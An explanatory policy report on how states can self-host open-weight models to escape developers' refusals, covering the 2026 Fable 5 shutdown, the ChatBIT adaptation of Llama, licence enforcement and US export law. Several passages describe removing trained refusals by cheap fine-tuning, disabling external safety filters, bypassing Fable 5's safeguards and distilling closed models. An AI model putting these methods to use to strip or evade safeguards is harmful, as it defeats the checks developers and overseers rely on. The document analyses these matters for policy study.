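# Self-hosted open-weight models as a way around AI developers' refusal

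## What changes when a state runs the model itself

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Most leading commercial models are closed. Anthropic, for example, keeps the weights of its Claude models private, and customers send their requests to servers that Anthropic or a partner controls, so a government that Anthropic turns away cannot keep using Claude. A government can run an open-weight model even if the developer objects. In 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese military did this with Llama, a model from Meta whose licence ruled out military use.

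Self-hosting means running a model on machines the user controls instead of the developer's servers. How much this frees a state from the developer depends on what the state has once it obtains the model file.

### The file and the service

A model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and its weights are numbers that each set the strength of one connection between units. During training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network, and a program adjusts the weights when the network's predictions are wrong. The first and largest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

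Training a model produces a file. Willison (2026) reported in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, has 753 billion weights and takes up 1.51 terabytes. That is about two bytes per weight, and the file fits on a hard drive from an ordinary electronics shop.

A model's weights don't change when it answers a request. Software splits the request into short pieces of text (tokens), converts them to numbers and passes those through the model's layers, where they are multiplied by the weights. This gives a probability for each possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. This process, called inference, doesn't need a connection to the developer. The *GLM-5.2* page on Hugging Face, a public repository of models, lists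 the few commands needed to start the model on a private server. Getting the right hardware is harder. Tom's Hardware noted that GLM-5.2 needs a cluster of business-grade chips or a workstation with very large memory, and its reviewer thought a hosted connection was the most practical way to use the model.

In a hosted service, the provider runs the model. The user sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer back but never sees the weights, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. There are many arrangements between this and self-hosting, and a confusing one is an open-weight model that somebody else hosts. The day after Z.ai published GLM-5.2, Willison could already reach it through nine providers. If a ministry rents the model from one of them, that host can cut it off, but the ministry can turn to the other eight, or download the weights if all nine refuse.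 Publishing the weights makes self-hosting possible, but plenty of users of open-weight models never do it.

Open-weight models also come with less than open-source ones. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and training code. A state with only the weights can run and alter the model but cannot repeat the process that produced it, which will matter when it wants a better one.

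### Three things that go by the name of refusal

A developer's refusal is a decision by people at a company not to build, sell, support or permit something. Such a refusal was at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. It leaves the customer without access to the model or without the company's labour.

A developer can forbid a use in its licence, but it has then already handed over the file and relies on legal terms to control what happens next. Özcan and colleagues cite the Llama case as a sign that such terms can do little after release. Other developers do not try to restrict use. Z.ai released *GLM-5.2* under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell the model "without restriction", provided they keep the copyright notice. A security service that downloads GLM-5.2 is therefore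 not getting around a refusal by Z.ai.

Finally, developers train models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a nerve agent. The training changes the weights, so a state that downloads them gets the refusals too. Hosts usually add filters, which are separate programs that check what goes in and what comes out. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had both, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how small automated classifiers blocked requests that looked like dangerous hacking. A blocked request and a trained refusal look much the same to the user, but a state running the model on its own machines would have to remove them in different ways. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that users of an open-weight model can simply disable safety tools that sit outside it. The trained refusal stays until somebody trains it away.

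A state that runs an open-weight model itself can train it to stop refusing, and this takes little data or money. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call safety training the only mitigation that still applies after release, and add that a small number of harmful training examples can undo it. Z.ai, which develops open-weight models, co-wrote that framework, so it is describing a weakness in its own safeguards. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, say that undoing safety training takes a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing.

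Trained refusals are also unlikely to be much of an obstacle to a state, because they respond to the wording of a request and the model can't reliably tell who is making it. Much of what a police ministry might want done, such as translating, summarising and sorting messages by topic, looks like ordinary office work.

### What a host can do, and what is left of it

According to Toh and Jain, a developer that hosts its own model can monitor use, limit its rate, spot anomalies, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards and discontinue the model. For refusal, the relevant powers are seeing what customers do, blocking an account, changing the model and switching it off.

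Anthropic used or prepared for all of these with Fable 5 within a month. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company required 30 days' retention of customer data so that it could study attempts to get past the safeguards. Anthropic also planned to detect and shut down any attempt that succeeded. At the end of June it changed the service by adding a new classifier that sent blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would also block more harmless requests during routine coding. Customers who disliked this could complain or leave, but they could not keep the earlier version.

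The developer has none of these powers over a copy on someone else's machines. It cannot see what the copy is doing or shut it down, and there is no account to close. It can publish a corrected version, but the correction takes effect only where users install it. Tse and colleagues mention watermarks and fingerprints that could help trace models derived from the original, but concede that both are harder to sustain once the weights are public. Even a lasting fingerprint would only identify the model and could not stop it from running.

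Self-hosting makes a state's use of a model harder to study. A hosting company has logs of what its customers did, but when a ministry runs a model on its own servers, only the ministry has the logs. Outsiders have to rely on procurement notices and research papers, which show what an institution wanted or tested but seldom what it put into service.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

A state that has the weights will often want to adapt them, usually by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Suppose a border agency wants a model that fills in its own report forms. Its engineers collect a few thousand old case notes, each paired with the finished form, and a training program adjusts the weights until the model's forms resemble the real ones. The model keeps its general command of language from pre-training, the expensive stage, which somebody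 else paid for. The same procedure removes trained refusals if the examples show the model complying. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but they can detect an abusive job and revoke the customer's access, as Toh and Jain observe. Nobody can do that when a state fine-tunes downloaded weights itself.

Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", usually a stronger model. Some researchers have got strong results from as few as 1,000 of the teacher's answers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The method needs only answers, so it works on closed models. A group of users can put a very large number of questions to a hosted model and train their own on the replies. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this to Claude, as Harvard Law Review recounts. A state that has been refused can use distillation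 to get part of a closed model's ability without holding its weights, and can then run the student itself like any other model file. But the questions must pass through the host, which may notice and block them, and distillation alone cannot produce a model better than the best one that already exists.

### Build-time and run-time leverage

A developer has build-time leverage when its work is needed to make a system, and run-time leverage when the system needs its continued cooperation to operate. For example, a ministry might hire a company to adapt a model and build the software around it. Until the handover, the company can quit and leave the system unfinished. After the handover, it has leverage only if it also hosts the model, in which case it can stop the system at any time.

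Self-hosting removes the developer's run-time leverage over the copy in question. It also removes nearly all build-time leverage for that model, because the developer has already done its share of the work for every user. The developer's remaining influence is whatever it put into the weights before publishing. Tse and colleagues regard the earliest choices as the most durable. If the developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, later users have no hidden knowledge to recover, and models trained this way resist hostile fine-tuning far better than models patched afterwards. Users can still supply the missing information when they run the model, for instance through a search tool. Filtering also suits some risks better than others. A developer can leave out papers on pathogens, but it is hard to see how it could make a viable product without the ability to read and classify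 text, which is most of what a censor needs.

### June 2026

In June 2026 a hosted model became unavailable, and an open-weight one came out within days. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had heavy safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

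At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about two of its models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models, including to foreign persons anywhere and to Anthropic's foreign employees. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, and kept its other models running. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown in *Fortune* early on Saturday.

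A letter of 26 June allowed a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* gives the usual figure of 18 days worldwide. That matches how long the controls lasted, but some Mythos customers regained access sooner and Fable users waited a day longer.

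Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 only to subscribers of its paid coding plan on 13 June, the day after the shutdown, and published the weights on 16 June, according to Willison. SemiAnalysis also dates the public repository to the 16th. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) instead dates the release under the MIT licence to 13 June and denies that the timing was a coincidence. The model is often described as a reply to the shutdown, but nobody could have trained it overnight. At most, Z.ai chose the release date and the slogan, "technical access without borders", with the shutdown in mind.

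Until GLM-5.2 became available to download on 16 June, Z.ai could have cut off any user of the model, just as Anthropic had cut off users of Fable 5. After that, it could not cut off anyone who had a copy. A foreign agency that had built a tool on Fable 5 that week lost it on the night of Friday 12 June, but an agency that downloaded GLM-5.2 four days later could keep using it for as long as its hardware worked, whatever Z.ai or the Chinese or US government decided.

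The episode is limited evidence about developers' refusal, because a government made the decision to cut access. It acted on legal authority that Harvard Law Review considers doubtful, and Anthropic complied while publicly disagreeing. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the government as using export law to compel the company. The shutdown shows that a host can withdraw a model from the whole world in an evening, but it provides very little evidence about when a company would choose to do so to a customer it wanted to keep. A state deciding what to depend on may not care whether the host or the host's government cuts access, since a hosted model exposes it to both.

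Z.ai released GLM-5.3 more cautiously than GLM-5.2. Citing the risk of misuse, it let vetted security partners test the model first, then opened hosted access, and published the full weights last, as Tse and colleagues describe. Copies of GLM-5.2 kept working, but anyone who wanted to run the newer model on their own machines had to wait for Z.ai to publish it. If Z.ai had decided not to, they would have been left with a frozen model, one that its user keeps running after losing access to newer releases. A state that holds the weights therefore controls the model it has. That may end the developer's leverage for good, or some may survive in the next release, in the skilled staff who make a model useful, or in the chips it runs on.

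## The 2024 adaptation of Llama by Chinese military researchers

In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a chatbot they had made by fine-tuning one of Meta's Llama models to answer military questions. Two worked for the Academy of Military Science (AMS), the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). Meta's licence terms banned military use. The paper became widely known only when Reuters reported on it on 1 November 2024. ChatBIT is now the usual example of a foreign military adapting an American model against the developer's wishes, although many retellings get the model, its score or its purpose wrong.

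### The team and its task

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a seven-page article in a defence journal of China's National University of Defense Technology. Zhang Huaping, the first author, was at the Beijing Institute of Technology, as were Li Chunjin and Li Yugang. ChatBIT is presumably named after the institute's initials. Wei Shunping was at Minzu University. The two military authors were from the AMS, Geng Guotong at its Military Science Information Research Center and Li Weiwei at its National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology. The paper lists one grant, from the Beijing Natural Science Foundation, a civilian funder. Judging by the affiliations and funding, this looks more like a university project with two military partners than a PLA programme.

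Open-source intelligence is intelligence drawn from public material, such as news reports, journals and official websites. It is unrelated to open-source software, though the shared name has confused some accounts of the case. Zhang and colleagues wanted a model that could answer an analyst's questions, such as what a foreign laboratory works on or how a weapon compares with its predecessor. They complained that existing models hallucinate, producing false statements in fluent prose, so analysts could not use the output directly.

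That task fits what else is known about Geng. *数智赋能国防科技情报研究范式重构* (Geng, Li and Zhao, 2024) discusses how digital tools could change the study of defence science and technology information. This kind of study is desk research about other countries' militaries, which is useful to an army but very different from choosing targets.

### How the researchers made ChatBIT

The team collected about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects from the internet and used them to fine-tune a Llama model with 13 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, a model of this size takes up about 26 gigabytes, so it fits in the memory of a single data-centre chip.

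Sunny Cheung, a China analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, reviewed the paper and others like it in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024). Cheung cites the paper when describing low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power and that the team apparently used. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every weight in the model, whereas LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to some of them. If *W* is one of the model's large grids of weights, the adapted model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* is a tall, narrow grid and *A* is a short, wide one. In a 13-billion-weight Llama, a typical *W* measures 5,120 by 5,120 and holds about 26 million numbers. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, together they hold about 82,000 numbers, which are the only ones that training has to adjust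 for that grid.

Zhang and colleagues' costs are unknown, but a very similar project gives a rough idea. In March 2023, researchers mostly from American universities fine-tuned the first 13-billion-weight Llama on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. LMSYS's announcement, *Vicuna* (2023), puts the training cost at around $300 for one day on eight chips, or 192 chip-hours. The same page lists 135,000 chip-hours for Meta's original training of the model, about 700 times as much. A university department could easily afford the fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues' paper had only six authors, though that doesn't show how much skill a working system would need.

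### A test against one rival

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with one other model, Vicuna-13B, on questions of military knowledge. They scored the answers with four standard measures of how much wording each answer shares with a reference answer.

| Measure | What it compares | ChatBIT's lead over Vicuna-13B, in points |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Short sequences of words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference | 2.39 |
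| ROUGE-1 | Single words | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-2 | Pairs of adjacent words | 2.26 |
| ROUGE-L | The longest series of words that both answers have in the same order | 1.59 |

These measures usually run from 0 to 100. The abstract gives ChatBIT's leads but not the scores, so ChatBIT may have performed well, or poorly but slightly better than Vicuna.

Shared wording is also a poor test of whether an answer is true. If the reference answer gives a radar's range as 400 kilometres and the model gives it as 40, nearly all the words match, but the model's answer is wrong by a factor of ten. Zhang and colleagues set out to reduce hallucination, but the four scores cannot establish their conclusion that ChatBIT's answers were more accurate and reliable.

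Cheung describes two sample questions from the paper that come closer. When asked about the United States Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT gave a full and correct account of the laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna answered incorrectly. ChatBIT also gave a detailed answer about the "combat power contribution rate", a Chinese concept for evaluating weapons, while Vicuna's answer was superficial. Two examples are weak evidence, because teams tend to pick ones that make their own model look good.

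Vicuna was a weak baseline. It was more than a year old when the paper came out, and its developers had warned that it might get facts wrong. Both models started from a 13-billion-parameter Llama, but ChatBIT was fine-tuned on military material and Vicuna on general chat, much of it presumably in English. It would have been surprising if ChatBIT had lost on military questions. The result suggests that the fine-tuning worked, but it doesn't show how ChatBIT would have compared with the best models of 2024.

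### Where the 90% figure came from

In the Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang (2024) incorrectly wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some other AI models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as "ChatGPT-4". Several outlets shortened this to the claim, also incorrect, that ChatBIT itself was 90% as capable as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known advanced model.

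The 90% figure goes back to Vicuna's launch, when its developers put 80 questions to several chatbots and had GPT-4 mark each answer out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 in total, which was 92% of the 693 scored by ChatGPT. The comparison was therefore with the ordinary ChatGPT of the time, and GPT-4 served only as the judge. LMSYS itself called the exercise "fun and non-scientific". Cheung's article, published on the same day as the Reuters report, said that Vicuna had "allegedly" reached about 90% of GPT-4's performance. Reuters referred to "some other AI models", although Zhang and colleagues' abstract names only one.

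These results cannot show how ChatBIT compares with GPT-4, because the Vicuna test used general questions and an AI judge, while the ChatBIT test used military questions and counted matching words. Pomfret and Pang warned that the Chinese researchers had not explained how they defined performance, but others tended to omit this caveat when they repeated the figure.

### Which Llama it was

Reports also disagree about which version of Llama the researchers adapted. Meta released the first LLaMA, in several sizes, on 24 February 2023 (Meta, *Introducing LLaMA*, 2023) and Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 (Meta, *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, 2023). Both included a model with 13 billion weights. Zhang and colleagues name "LLaMA-13B" in both the Chinese and English versions of their abstract.

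The wording of Reuters' report changed as it circulated. In one copy, the team used a Llama 2 13B model "released in February 2023", which is the release date of the first Llama. Another copy omits the date, leaving a broken sentence. The copy in Pakistan Today has "an earlier Llama 13B", without the 2. By then, Nover's *Meta’s AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* had repeated the mistake that Llama 2 came out in February 2023.

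Cheung also calls the model Llama 2, but the base was much more likely the first LLaMA. The details given include a training corpus of one trillion tokens and a research paper from February 2023, which fit the earlier model. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported the same token count for the first 13-billion-weight LLaMA when it appeared, and Meta trained Llama 2 on about twice as many tokens. Some doubt remains because researchers sometimes write "LLaMA" for any model in the family.

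This matters because Meta released the two models on different terms. Meta approved researchers' access to the first LLaMA case by case, and its *LLaMA License Agreement* allowed only non-commercial research. It also prohibited use for "military purposes" and any research or development relating to surveillance. Copies leaked online within about a week of the release, and neither Reuters nor Cheung reports how the ChatBIT team got its copy. If the team did start from this model, neither Meta's vetting of applicants nor its licence prevented it.

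Meta made Llama 2 publicly available to download and permitted most commercial use. Its *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* bans "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", the wording Reuters quoted, but does not mention surveillance. ChatBIT broke the military ban whichever version of Llama it was built on. The version could matter more for a police force, since the first Llama's licence barred even research on surveillance.

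The first licence also ended automatically if the user broke it. The ChatBIT team would therefore have lost its right to use the model as soon as it began military work, though it would still have had its copy.

### Papers on jamming, war games and policing

Reuters found two more Chinese papers that used Llama. One came from the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned aircraft maker that the US government has designated as having ties to the PLA. Its researchers used Llama 2 to help train a program that chooses how an aircraft should jam enemy radar. According to Cheung, Llama set the broad parameters of the jamming, and a second program made rapid adjustments during the encounter. The second program learned by reinforcement, trying actions and keeping those that earned a higher numerical reward. In one simulation, the combination raised the reward by about 25 to 31%.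 The researchers chose both the simulated opponent and the reward, so the gain may not carry over to a real radar.

The other paper, also from June 2024, was about "intelligence policing", in which a model could extract the important facts from police reports, summarise incidents and sort them by type, leaving officers more time for emergencies. Researchers were studying how to apply such techniques in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province. Cheung also describes a case that Reuters did not mention, in which researchers at an institute of the arms manufacturer NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises.

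These papers suggest that ChatBIT was not an isolated project. By autumn 2024, at least four groups in or near China's security sector had worked with Llama, with different aims. Cheung told Reuters that this was the first substantial evidence that PLA experts had been "systematically researching" open models for military purposes. The papers support this claim about research, but not a heading in Cheung's own article that describes Llama-based models as "deployed" for predictive policing and electronic warfare. The text under that heading describes a simulation and a study.

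Descriptions of ChatBIT have been inflated in the same way. Zhang and colleagues wrote that with further refinement they would explore uses in "strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making". Many technical papers close with plans of this kind. A year later, *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, said the model was designed to support battlefield intelligence and operational decisions.

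Nobody has shown that the PLA ever put ChatBIT into service. According to Cheung, AMS experts thought its performance showed it was ready for deployment, but Pomfret and Pang found nothing in the paper about whether anyone had fielded it, and they could not confirm its abilities. China's defence ministry, the institutions and the researchers did not answer their questions, which proves little because an army has no reason to announce which chatbot its analysts use. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, later judged it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry had built intelligence tools on foreign models, including Meta's, as well as on Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. That makes some practical use of Llama plausible, but it does not show that anyone used ChatBIT.

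### Meta's reply

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use of Meta's models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". A company spokesperson added that the "alleged role of a single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI.

It was fair to call the model "outdated", since Meta had released Llama 3.2 in September 2024 and the likely base of ChatBIT was 20 months old. However, the word "single" was inaccurate because the AVIC and NORINCO papers used a different version, Llama 2.

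Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the team had achieved much with 100,000 records, which Pineau called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. But those tokens are used in pre-training, which Meta had already done, and Vicuna's developers had fine-tuned their model on fewer records than the Chinese team. Pineau also asked what new abilities had resulted, which is a stronger objection. A small set of examples can teach a model a field's vocabulary and style, and some facts, but it is unlikely to make a 13-billion-parameter model reason much better.

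Meta said nothing about making the team stop. Nover reported that the company had taken unspecified action against the developers, but according to Reuters, Meta said only that it had taken measures to prevent misuse, which may refer to its general safeguards. Reuters noted that Meta had limited ways to enforce its terms on a public model. Meta learned of the project from a published paper, or from reporters who had read it, and could do little more than say it disapproved.

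### Meta's exception for US national security

On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to the US military. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) that US government agencies working on defence and national security could use the models, along with contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. He said the software company Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents for technicians, and Scale AI, which prepares data and models for other organisations, was fine-tuning it for planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Deccan Herald reported that Meta also extended access to the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

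The Reuters story may have affected when Meta made its announcement, and perhaps its tone, but it cannot have started the military work, which was already under way. The timing suggests that Meta was partly trying to repair its reputation in Washington. Two people with knowledge of the company described executives who already feared harsh regulation of open models and grew more worried after the Reuters story, according to the same report. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024), published on the day of the announcement, describes a version of Llama 3 that Scale AI had fine-tuned over "the last year" and that officials were already trying out on classified networks. Llama 3 dated only from April 2024, so "the last year" is probably too long, but Scale AI could not have built such a system and installed it on classified networks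 in the three days between the Reuters story and the announcement. The Intercept (2024) places Scale AI's use of the model after the policy change, which is hard to reconcile with DefenseScoop's account.

Meta made an exception for particular users but kept the general ban. Its 2025 terms for Llama 4 still prohibit military, warfare and espionage uses. MediaPost's *Meta Makes Its AI Models Available To US Military, Government Allies* reports that Meta first extended permission to more allied governments in Europe and Asia. In September 2025, Meta extended it to every US federal department under an arrangement with the General Services Administration, according to its *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* (2025).

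Meta's permission gave American agencies a lawful basis for military use of Llama, whose weights they could already download like anyone else. That legal basis matters a good deal to a US contractor and probably very little to the AMS. Permission also brought the agencies help from companies. Amazon and Microsoft hosted Llama on secure clouds for governments, IBM brought it to national security agencies' own data centres, and Scale AI's engineers adapted it to particular missions. The ChatBIT team had to do its own hosting and adaptation.

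## The case that publishing the weights ends the developer's leverage

Meta could disapprove of ChatBIT but could not stop it, and some writers think that every developer who publishes weights ends up in the same position. Khawam (2026) sums up the problem in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, written for Lawfare, a US site about law and national security: "Once model weights are published, developers lose control." Khawam applies this claim only to developers, and thinks governments can still use export controls if they pick the right "chokepoints".

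The US government had said something similar in 2024. *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of a report by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), warned that "countries of concern" could build American open-weight models into their military and intelligence work. The models were cheap and could run on networks with poor outside connections, which suits an army. Because these countries could run the models locally, American developers could not tell when or how they were doing so. Parts of the chapter are now out of date. Many American open-weight models were then better than most closed models made elsewhere, and a state that Washington distrusted had few alternatives as good. Today it could use GLM-5.2, but the argument about control does not depend on who made the model.

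The argument is most convincing when it starts from what a developer needs to have leverage over a customer. The developer must be able to find out what the customer is doing, object, and make the customer worse off for continuing. That takes logs, an account it can close, a server it can switch off, a contract that a court will enforce, or a government willing to step in. Once a state has downloaded the weights, the developer no longer has the first three. It has only the law and whatever it did to the model before it knew who would use it.

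Some companies now use the argument to sell their services. After the shutdown of June 2026, the US defence contractor Palantir advised its customers to adopt open-weight models so that they could "control their fate", according to Lawfare. Palantir had a commercial interest in giving this advice, since it earns money by installing software on its customers' systems, but the advice would have made sense to a customer who had lost access to Fable 5 overnight.

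### Recall, monitoring and shutdown

A developer cannot recall a model from a state that has downloaded it against the developer's wishes. Carmakers can recall faulty cars because they know who bought them and the owners want them repaired, but the developer does not know who has the model, and the state does not want it fixed. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models have "no undo button". dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on AI regulation, treats this irreversibility as the best argument for blocking an open-weight release, but would require extraordinary evidence before a government blocked one.

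A developer can delete its own copy of the weights and ask others to delete theirs. In March 2023, after the first LLaMA leaked, Meta sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a site that hosts software, and GitHub took down a program that downloaded the leaked weights. People kept sharing the weights over file-sharing networks.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks people give up on this kind of measure too easily. The usual objection, which MacCarthy quotes from the reporter Tony Peng, is that published weights "are shared globally in minutes", so a ban would hurt only law-abiding users. MacCarthy replies that most users get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or rent servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. A ban would push a dangerous model underground, and ordinary companies would not go looking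 for it there.

This is a fair answer for ordinary companies. MacCarthy concedes, however, that US law cannot easily reach offshore facilities and foreign customers, and hopes that cooperation with China will close that gap. A foreign ministry of defence with its own servers would be just as hard to reach, and if it suspects that a ban is coming, it only has to download the weights first. Moreover, the power MacCarthy describes belongs to governments rather than developers. A developer that regrets a release can ask Hugging Face for help, but it cannot order a cloud company to stop running the model.

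Publishing the weights also prevents the developer from monitoring people who run the model on their own hardware. OpenAI told the NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to detect, study and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It argued that if it had published the weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware, "never interacting with the original developer". OpenAI sells access to closed models and had an interest in making this argument, but it is right about how publishing the weights would have let the hackers avoid monitoring.

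The NTIA also noted that the hackers had chosen a closed model although open-weight ones were available. They may not have expected anyone to be watching, or they may have accepted the risk because GPT-4 was so much better. If they accepted the risk for that reason, a developer keeps some leverage over states as long as its closed models stay well ahead. But the hackers had not downloaded a model, so their choice is weak evidence about a developer's control over a copy that a state already has. The NTIA admitted that it did not know how much open-weight models added to foreign military research overall.

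It is even harder to imagine a developer switching off a downloaded model. Developers usually share weights in a format that stores numbers and labels and cannot run a program, so the file cannot contact the developer or count down to an expiry date. A developer could put such a check in the software that loads the model, but a state's engineers could delete the check or write their own loader. The model also has no access to the current date unless the software running it includes the date in the prompt.

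### What a licence can enforce

A licence is permission to do something that the owner could otherwise forbid, such as copying a work. A use restriction is a condition attached to that permission. The licence for BLOOM, a model that the international research group BigScience released in 2022, let anyone copy and modify the weights but prohibited a list of uses, including predicting whether a person would commit a crime. Anyone who passed on a modified version had to impose the same restrictions on the next user.

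If somebody breaks such a condition, normally only the licensor can sue. Suppose a police force uses a model to track a journalist in breach of the terms. The journalist may have a case under privacy or human rights law, but usually not under the licence, because they were never a party to it. Enforcing the licence therefore depends on whether the developer finds out and cares enough to pay for a lawsuit.

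The developer could sue for breach of contract or copyright infringement. A contract claim works only against someone who accepted the contract, and an engineer who got the weights from a colleague on a hard drive may never have done so. A copyright claim doesn't require an agreement, but the weights must be protected by copyright. That is doubtful in the United States, where copyright protects works by human authors, because a training program calculates the weights. Developers have little reason to test this on a model they gave away free, since they would struggle to show that they had lost any money.

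Enforcing a licence against a foreign army involves several more obstacles, as the ChatBIT case shows. If the team had used Llama 2, the licence would have sent disputes to California courts. Foreign states are generally immune from lawsuits in American courts under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, but the Act makes an exception for commercial activity. Meta could argue that taking out a software licence is commercial, and the PLA would presumably answer that military research is a sovereign activity. Meta would then have to prove how the Academy of Military Science was using the model, and the records would be on the academy's own computers.

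Even if Meta won, it would gain very little. The same Act protects a foreign state's military property from seizure, so Meta could not collect damages from that property, and no American official could enter a Chinese institute to check that the files were gone. Meta could sue in China instead, but a Chinese court seems very unlikely to order the army to delete a useful model at an American company's request. The Beijing Institute of Technology, the civilian partner, would have been an easier target, but there is no sign that Meta sued it either.

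A developer's own government can be nearly as hard to stop. If a US agency infringes a copyright, federal law lets the owner claim compensation but does not let a court order the agency to stop. An American developer that objected to its government's use of published weights could therefore at best win compensation.

Licence restrictions have some force against private companies. A defence contractor with offices in California has lawyers who will read the licence, assets that a court can seize, and other customers who may question its conduct. If a state depends on such contractors, the restrictions may raise its costs or limit whom it can hire, but they don't constrain soldiers and civil servants who do the work themselves.

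### Why US export law leaves published weights alone

A developer that cannot enforce its own terms might hope its government will do so through export law. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technical information companies need a licence to export. Its rules exempt software that is already widely available to the public. According to Harvard Law Review, this exemption reflects the First Amendment's protection of free access to information.

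The constitutional worry dates back to the 1990s, when the US government restricted exports of encryption software and programmers who wanted to post their code online sued. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, the form of a program that people write and read. That reasoning fits model weights less well, since nobody can learn much from reading a list of 753 billion numbers. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would still build First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme.

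The exception also has a practical reason. An export licence covers a particular item going to a particular recipient, and a public download has no particular recipient. To apply for licences, a developer would have to check who each user was, and an article in Just Security points out that this would end the open access that defines these models.

The clearest example of the exemption is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, days before it left office. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes it as the first US export restriction on model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take nearly four months of continuous running to reach that total. Anyone exporting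 such a model's weights needed a licence, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial.

BIS wrote the rule to be hard to evade. BIS (2025) claimed authority over covered weights produced outside the United States if the computers that produced them fell under its chip controls. Fine-tuning or compressing a foreign-made model did not exempt it from the rule.

None of this applied to models whose weights the developer had published. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the rule did "not in any way inhibit" the publication of open weights, and Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, written by a law firm for its clients, confirms that freely available weights were exempt. BIS would probably have refused to let a company send one copy of a very large model to a customer in a restricted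 country, but the company could post the same file on a public website, where that customer and everyone else could download it without permission.

A powerful open-weight release could also weaken the case for controlling closed models. A developer had to compare its closed model with published open-weight models to find out whether the control applied, a task that the National Law Review thought likely to cause headaches. The comparison was sensible enough, because there is little point in guarding a model that is no better than one anybody can download.

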